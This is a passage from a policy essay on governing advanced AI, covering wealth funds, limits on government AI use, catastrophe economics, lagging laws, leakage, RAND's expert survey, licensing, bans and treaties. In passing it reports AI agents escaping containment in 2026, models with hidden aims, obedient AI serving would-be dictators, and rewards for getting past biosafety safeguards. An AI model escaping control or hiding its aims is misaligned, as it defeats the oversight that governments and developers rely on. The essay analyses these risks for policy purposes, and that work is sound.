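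Governments have made tax changes this large before. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) points to the modern income tax of the early twentieth century and the later rise of value-added taxes, and notes that such reforms sometimes came late. With advanced AI, delay is a bigger problem if the people who would pay the new tax are gaining political power while the reform waits.

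### Does sharing the money also share the power?

Government payments can replace workers' wages but not their ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could even weaken democracy, because the government would no longer need its citizens' taxes while the citizens would need its payments. Officials could then threaten to withhold the money.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget gap, vetoed about half of the money, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. The state's highest court upheld the cut. Voters then elected a new governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but people can challenge a cut this way only where elections work.

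Giving people shares in their own names, which Growiec and colleagues call universal basic capital, would make the income from them harder for a politician to cut off. But Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply, which helped a few buyers gain control of the economy. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this.

Shares usually come with votes, so a wealth fund has to decide who casts them. Norway's fund limits itself to 10% of any one company, a limit Altman's scheme would exceed in its fifth year. If officials cast the votes, the government would partly own the companies it is supposed to regulate, and would lose money whenever it restricted them. If nobody casts them, the public gets money but no influence over the companies. A reasonable compromise would be to have the votes cast by elected trustees who are independent of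 both the companies and the government.

Limits on the government's own use of AI may matter more than income support, wealth funds or new taxes. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains, dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, but obedient AI systems could do both. OpenAI proposes "clear legal and technical limits" on how governments deploy AI, along with more oversight. A law could require a court order before an agency uses AI to combine citizens' private records, and a named officer's approval for every arrest. Technical limits could make a police system reject commands that lack the required court order, and send a record of every request to the legislature.

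The earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that a company's refusal is not enough, because the government can buy from another company. A leader trying to seize power may also ignore the law, so it helps if no single official can switch off the technical limits on AI. Legislators would need to add these limits before AI replaces many soldiers and police officers, while people in those jobs can still refuse orders.

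Public input and company governance are weaker protections unless they lead to binding decisions. OpenAI wants representative groups of citizens to help shape how AI systems behave. In 2016, Ireland set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, which recommended legalising abortion. The recommendation mattered because a national referendum followed in 2018. An AI company can ignore a similar panel's advice. Directors with public-interest duties, like those at Anthropic, have similar freedom. A panel veto over a few important decisions, such as whether to sell surveillance tools to governments, would give both protections some binding force.

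### Would economic security make safety policy easier to pass?

Even if income support does little to share power, it might help indirectly by making people feel more secure. People who fear losing their jobs or homes may vote for politicians who promise to dismantle institutions, or accept any risk for the chance of growth. If they felt secure, they may be more willing to give up some growth for the sake of caution.

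Protecting incomes may help keep politics stable. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found in 2019 that support for the UK Independence Party rose more in places that were more affected by the British government's benefit cuts after 2010. This does not show that economically secure voters would support AI audits or limits on training.

Carbon pricing is a closer test, because governments have tried paying people to accept a costly policy meant to prevent a future danger. Canada returned most of the money from its consumer carbon charge to households. In 2022, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that such rebates had done little to increase public support in Canada or Switzerland, partly because many people did not know how much they were getting. Canada dropped the consumer charge in 2025. Nobody seems to have tested whether similar payments would increase support for costly policies to reduce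 AI risks.

A wealth fund could even turn voters against caution in AI development. If a $10 trillion fund held mostly AI shares and a pause in development cut the fund's value by 20%, everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $235. OpenAI's plan to diversify the fund would only partly solve this problem, since many other companies will depend on AI too.

Some critics think the economic ideas distract from safety rules. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called OpenAI's list "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht argued that changes this large will not happen by themselves, and that the industry could use its lobbying money to support them if it were serious.

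The US Senate's rules also treat the two kinds of policy differently. A wealth fund could probably pass with a simple majority through a process open to tax bills, but that process excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A law letting the government block a dangerous model would therefore probably still need 60 votes, however secure voters felt.

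## Where does economic policy stop working against catastrophe?

The power to block a model matters most where incentives fail. Taxes, fines, insurance premiums and prizes all work by making people compare amounts of money. That comparison helps little when the loss is permanent, nobody can estimate how likely it is, the technology changes faster than the rules, or the people taking the risk live under another government.

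### What can money not repair?

A court can make a developer pay for a hospital's ruined computers. It can also award money to the families of patients who died, but money cannot undo the deaths. Compensation would be impossible after extinction because nobody would be alive to receive it.

Fees that a developer pays in advance avoid this problem, but a government can't easily correct them. An insurer that charges too little for flood cover learns this from a few years of claims and raises its premiums. A government that charges too little for the risk of a permanent catastrophe may have no clear evidence of its mistake until the catastrophe happens.

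Permanence also changes which decision is best. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring society $10 billion in benefits, with a 5% chance that the model also causes $100 billion in harm. Publishing today is worth $5 billion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if six more months of testing would cost $1 billion and show for certain whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth $8.5 billion on average, which is a 95% chance of the $10 billion in benefits, minus the $1 billion cost of the delay.

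If the developer could recall a dangerous model after only $1 billion of harm, giving up the model's benefits, publishing today would be worth $9.45 billion and waiting would be a mistake. The value of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, is large here only because nobody can actually take the weights back.

Climate economists have argued over the same problem. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that "wait and see" is sensible for pollution that clears quickly. But about 35% of the carbon dioxide that people emit remains in the air after a century, and about 20% after a thousand years. Copies of a published AI model do not decay, although better defences can make an old model less dangerous.

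Caution can cause permanent losses too. Weitzman points out that some of the money spent on clean energy might turn out to be wasted and couldn't be recovered. If a delayed AI model would have helped to cure a disease, some patients will die during the delay. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if people are likely to learn something useful before they have to decide.

### Can anyone put a price on the worst case?

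MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These are careful opinions, but no one can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) explains why this lack of experience can overwhelm an economic analysis. The article is about the climate, but it lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen comparable possible catastrophes.

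The argument starts from the fact that people see many ordinary events and few extreme ones, so they know the middle of a probability distribution much better than its ends. If yearly damage follows a bell curve, its standard deviation measures the usual spread around the average. Someone who knows the exact curve would put the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above average at 1 in 3.5 million, but someone estimating the curve from five past observations should put it at about 1 in 200, because the true spread may be much wider than those observations suggest.

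Uncertainty about the curve thus produces a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Weitzman combines this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In the usual formula, the value of that dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it rises faster than the probability falls, the expected benefit of protection becomes infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

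A simpler example with invented numbers shows why the largest accidents can account for most of the expected damage. Suppose an AI accident costing $1 billion has a 12.5% chance each year. Each tenfold increase in damage makes an accident five times rarer in one case and twenty times rarer in the other.

| Damage | Yearly chance if five times rarer | Expected yearly loss | Expected yearly loss if twenty times rarer |
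|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12.5% | $125 million | $125 million |
| $10 billion | 2.5% | $250 million | $63 million |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | $500 million | $31 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $16 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | $2 billion | $8 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.004% | $4 billion | $4 million |

If accidents become only five times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the total expected loss depends on the largest accident included. It is under $1.9 billion for accidents up to $1 trillion, and nearly $7.9 billion for accidents up to $100 trillion. If they become twenty times rarer, the total stays below $250 million no matter how large the accidents included. A regulator would struggle to tell which case is true, because in both the most likely ten-year record contains no $10 billion accident.

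The economist William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, disputes how often the extreme result applies. In Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the conclusion is that the necessary conditions are limited. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version in which the expected loss is finite only if

α < k + 2

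Here α is risk aversion, and k measures how quickly the probability falls as consumption approaches zero, with a smaller k meaning a fatter tail. The loss is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5 but infinite when α is 3.5 and k is 1, so a fat tail alone does not produce the dismal result.

Nordhaus also finds it unrealistic to give a last dollar infinite value. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's formula would have society pay even at a one-in-ten-billion chance of impact, or far lower, which no real society would do. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) caps that value, and the infinite result disappears. Pindyck adds that with some caps, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one.

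Weitzman agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but argues that setting a ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on where the economist sets it. Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI safety are similarly sensitive to the assumed value of a life.

For policymakers, the most useful objection to Weitzman's theorem is that it does not include any policies. Nordhaus points out that if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their danger should not affect how much anyone spends. Likewise, an enormous possible loss from AI justifies a particular tax or audit only if the measure makes that loss less likely. The measure could also create dangers of its own, such as giving a government too much power.

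Weitzman thought in 2009 that climate change was more worrying than other possible catastrophes, partly because scientists already had disturbing estimates for it. An article in Resources, the magazine of an environmental think tank, now describes AI as "like climate change on steroids", because its worst risks are also global and possibly irreversible but could arrive within years. The comparison is fair on timing, but we still lack the probabilities a government would need to calculate the right tax, premium or deposit. A government would do better to set and enforce a limit it can defend.

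### How far behind would a new law be?

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If the trend holds, time horizons would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. A law written for systems that can do a few days' work alone would then apply to systems that can run a whole project.

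Legal definitions can go out of date even sooner. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, gives the example of California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have taken another bill. Congress is slower still, and only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

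Prices become outdated in the same way. Suppose a government charges developers the correct fee for each unit of computing power, and better methods then double the danger of each unit every year. After three years, the fee is an eighth of what it should be. A regulator could raise it, but developers would oppose every increase.

Liability law adapts better to new models, because a court can decide whether a developer was careless without a list of models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, defends this kind of durable, general law and argues that a rushed response to technology is more dangerous than the technology itself. That is a good reason not to write detailed rules for each new model. But a lawsuit over an accident in 2026 might not end until 2030, and the ruling would then give developers guidance on a system they had replaced long before.

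Winter and Bullock would let an agency update definitions instead of writing them into a statute. They also favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require outside approval once a model can run a cyberattack on a power grid without help. Congress would debate the rule in advance, and it could take effect the day a test showed that a model had this capability. Since the developer would have a reason to avoid the test, someone else should run it.

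### Do national rules reach foreign and downloadable models?

When one country restricts pollution, some of the polluting industry moves abroad, which economists call leakage. Suppose an American tax stops ten risky AI training runs, but four of them go ahead in another country instead. The world still has six fewer risky runs. But if each run abroad is two and a half times as dangerous as each run the tax stopped, because the developers there are less careful, the total risk is unchanged.

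Governments can reduce leakage by controlling access to their markets. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and since 2026 the EU's carbon border charge has covered imports such as steel and cement. Governments could put a similar charge on foreign AI services, but it would not work on AI that is free to download, because there is no price to base the charge on and downloads do not pass through customs.

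Once a developer has published a model's weights, incentives aimed at that developer come too late. A government can order cloud companies not to host the model, which would hinder an attacker who needs to rent computers, but someone who owns enough chips can run it privately. Liability could discourage publication if the developer expected to pay for harm that others cause with the model, but an American court has little power over a foreign company with no American assets.

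Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely overall, because authoritarian states would continue the research. Their doubt is reasonable but probably too broad. Foreign developers who learn from American models would also slow down if American companies did, as the AI Futures Project argued about China. The objection is much stronger against a permanent restriction, which would give foreign developers time to learn to do without American help.

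### What did RAND's experts expect to work?

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy which measures could reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The three work at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see how the group answered and then reconsider. The specialists rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three online rounds in January and February 2025.

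The panel was not optimistic. It considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end it had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. It rated two categories as the most promising:

- incentives to find and disclose risks;
- voluntary safety standards.

The experts considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising measures. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest focusing on measures that don't need the federal government, such as action by states, industry and nonprofit groups.

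The low rating for audits fits this pessimism about Washington. A mandatory audit needs a law, a standard, qualified auditors and access to company secrets, and the panel doubted that Washington would pass the law. A disclosure programme needs much less, since a company can offer $50,000 to anyone who gets past its safeguards against biological weapons and promise not to sue the people who try. Romanosky and colleagues recommend this legal protection, known as a safe harbour, because researchers who test a model without permission may be breaking its terms of use or the law.

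A measure that is easy to introduce can still be too weak. A reward for finding faults can uncover those that outsiders can detect in a model they can use. It is unlikely to reveal a hidden aim in a model that the company uses only internally, and it does not force the company to repair anything. Another RAND report, *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, lists further steps that businesses and civil society can take under existing laws, but these also depend on the goodwill of those taking them.

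With 24 people on the panel, one person's change of mind moves a result by about four percentage points. The experts also answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, before METR's study at Anthropic, and before any American state required audits of frontier developers, which Illinois did 17 months after the last round. This suggests that the feasibility ratings became outdated quickly, although the panel did expect more from states than from Congress, which had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. The study is better evidence of what informed Americans thought politically possible in early 2025 than of which measures would prevent a catastrophe.

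Opinion has since shifted at the Institute for Law & AI, where Winter and Bullock work. After AI agents escaped containment in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, the institute's managing director for US policy, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate, to be in place before the next major incident.

### Would licences, bans or treaties work better?

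A law could require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, as the MONITOR Act would, or even before training one. Licensing doesn't require anyone to put a price on the danger, or the developer to be rich enough to pay for the harm.

A regulator that approves or refuses advanced models needs a test of safety, but no audit can yet show that a model will stay under control in new conditions. The regulator would have to refuse every advanced model if it demanded proof, or accept today's tests and risk approving a model that would not stay under control.

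Winter and Bullock add that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. They also blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution that reactors could have prevented. They do not conclude that governments should stay out altogether, noting that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

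Some legislators want to go beyond licensing. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If a loss would be permanent and nobody can say how likely it is, a ban lets regulators avoid having to put a price on the risk.

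But legislators would still have to define what they are forbidding. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the bill would reach systems people already use. A narrower definition would spare those systems but make it easier to build something dangerous just outside it. Casar has since called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be narrower, but it would also be hard to define because AI already does part of the research at leading companies.

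A ban would also give up AI's benefits. Winter and Bullock are not convinced that AI's possible harms are more "infinite" than its possible benefits, since AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This is a better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause, which would postpone most of the benefits instead of losing them.

Only an international agreement would deal properly with leakage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Winter and Bullock cite as a successful intervention, limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. But those chemicals offered no military advantage, and industry found substitutes for them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to discover.

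Large AI data centres are easier to find than weapons laboratories because they need a lot of electricity and many specialised chips. Inspectors could count the chips and check how they were being used. Inspection would become harder if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance that a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development would soon become law in the United States or Europe. They also think such a treaty would be bad policy.

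### Should governments prepare now and decide later?

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose a middle course, which they call radical optionality. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) lists the argument's four assumptions. Within ten years, AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what form it will take or how best to govern it. Its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable. And it takes years to build an agency that can provide such oversight, so governments cannot wait for the danger to become obvious.

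Most of the measures they recommend would give governments more information:

- companies would report safety tests and security measures to a federal agency, and publish the less sensitive parts;
- employees could report serious dangers without being punished, even if no law had been broken;
- governments would hire far more AI specialists and pay for more testing;
- companies would get detailed security standards, and would have to meet them to win federal contracts;
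- Congress would not cancel state laws until it had a federal replacement.

These measures would require little of developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify it. That reasoning could justify almost any programme, as could Jones's estimate of what prevention is worth. It is less risky here because Winter and Bullock apply it only to measures that barely restrict anyone, so a measure that fails mostly wastes money.

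Libertarians may worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agency. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because the government's dispute with Anthropic showed them that an official can use powers meant for wartime to punish a company over a contract. Instead, they suggest officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

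People who want stricter rules will find the plan too slow. Bullock (2026) replies that it would still be better than the status quo, and that they can support it while campaigning for more. A harder problem is deciding when to stop preparing and start regulating. If an agency takes three years to build and dangerous systems arrive in two, a government that waits for the agency will in practice leave those systems unregulated. Clear evidence of the danger may also come only with the disaster. Congress could reduce this problem by passing if-then rules now, so that stronger powers take effect without a new vote once set conditions are met.

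### Are economic tools rivals to a ban?

Bullock considers liability and insurance compatible with radical optionality. Economic measures can also help enforce a prohibition by making it cheaper to comply and more expensive to refuse, as they did for ozone-destroying chemicals. The United States phased out these chemicals partly with tradable production allowances and a tax that began in 1990. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

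A limit on AI training would need similar support. Suppose a company with $50 billion expects to gain $20 billion from a secret training run and has a 25% chance of being caught. Only a fine of more than $80 billion would deter it, and it could not pay that much. If inspectors and informants raise the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $40 billion is enough. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who expose large financial frauds 10% to 30% of the money it collects. A similar reward could persuade an engineer to report a secret run.

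Economic tools weaken a ban when they turn a forbidden act into something a company can buy. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they were paying for. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. An AI company might similarly treat a $1 million penalty as the price of breaking a rule. Taxes on AI could also weaken a ban by giving the government a financial stake in the industry, as a wealth fund would.

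The penalty for breaking a ban on a catastrophic activity should therefore be one that no company could treat as a business expense. A court could order the company to delete the model and give up the chips used to train it, and could send the responsible executives to prison. None of these penalties would work after an extinction, so inspectors would have to find the training run before it finished.
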